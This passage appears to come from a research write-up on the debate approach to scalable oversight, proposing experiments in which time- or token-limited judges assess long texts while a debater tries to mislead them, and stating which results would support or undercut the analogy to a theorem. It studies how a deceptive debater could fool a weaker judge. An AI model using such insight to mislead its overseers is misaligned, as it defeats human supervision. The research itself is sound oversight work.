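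The experimenters also need to know how often judges get single steps wrong. The same people could check individual sums and passages in a separate session, including the passages that Alice found most useful for misleading others. If a judge is right 99% of the time at each step and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 94% for the shortest text, which has six steps, and 88% for the longest, which has 13. At 95% per step, the chances are 74% and 51%. The experimenters could use these figures to estimate how much accuracy should decline with length even if the debate format works perfectly, although some slips would not change the verdict.

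Experimenters could give token-limited AI judges the same test, allotting tokens instead of seconds for each halving or each word. Because a model can process the whole text in a single step, the experimenters would have to choose questions it cannot answer without reasoning.

The analogy would be stronger if, as the texts grew, unaided judges fell towards 50%, the score for guessing, while judges with a debate declined no faster than expected from their step errors. The number of turns should also matter. If the debate always stops after two halvings, the final passage grows from 250 words to 31,250, which is too long for the judge to read within either budget. In theory, these judges should fail on the longer texts and judges with enough turns should not. Success under the logarithmic budget would be especially strong evidence, since the judge's time would only double while the text became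 125 times longer.

It would count against the analogy if judges with a debate lost accuracy with length about as fast as unaided judges, despite strong debaters, enough time to finish and few errors on single steps. People would then be failing to combine steps that they can do separately, and removing the time limit for some of these judges would show whether haste was the cause. It would also count against the analogy if quotations from each side helped as much as a full debate at every length, because the benefit would then come from finding the right passage rather than from the exchange that Theorem 1 relies on.
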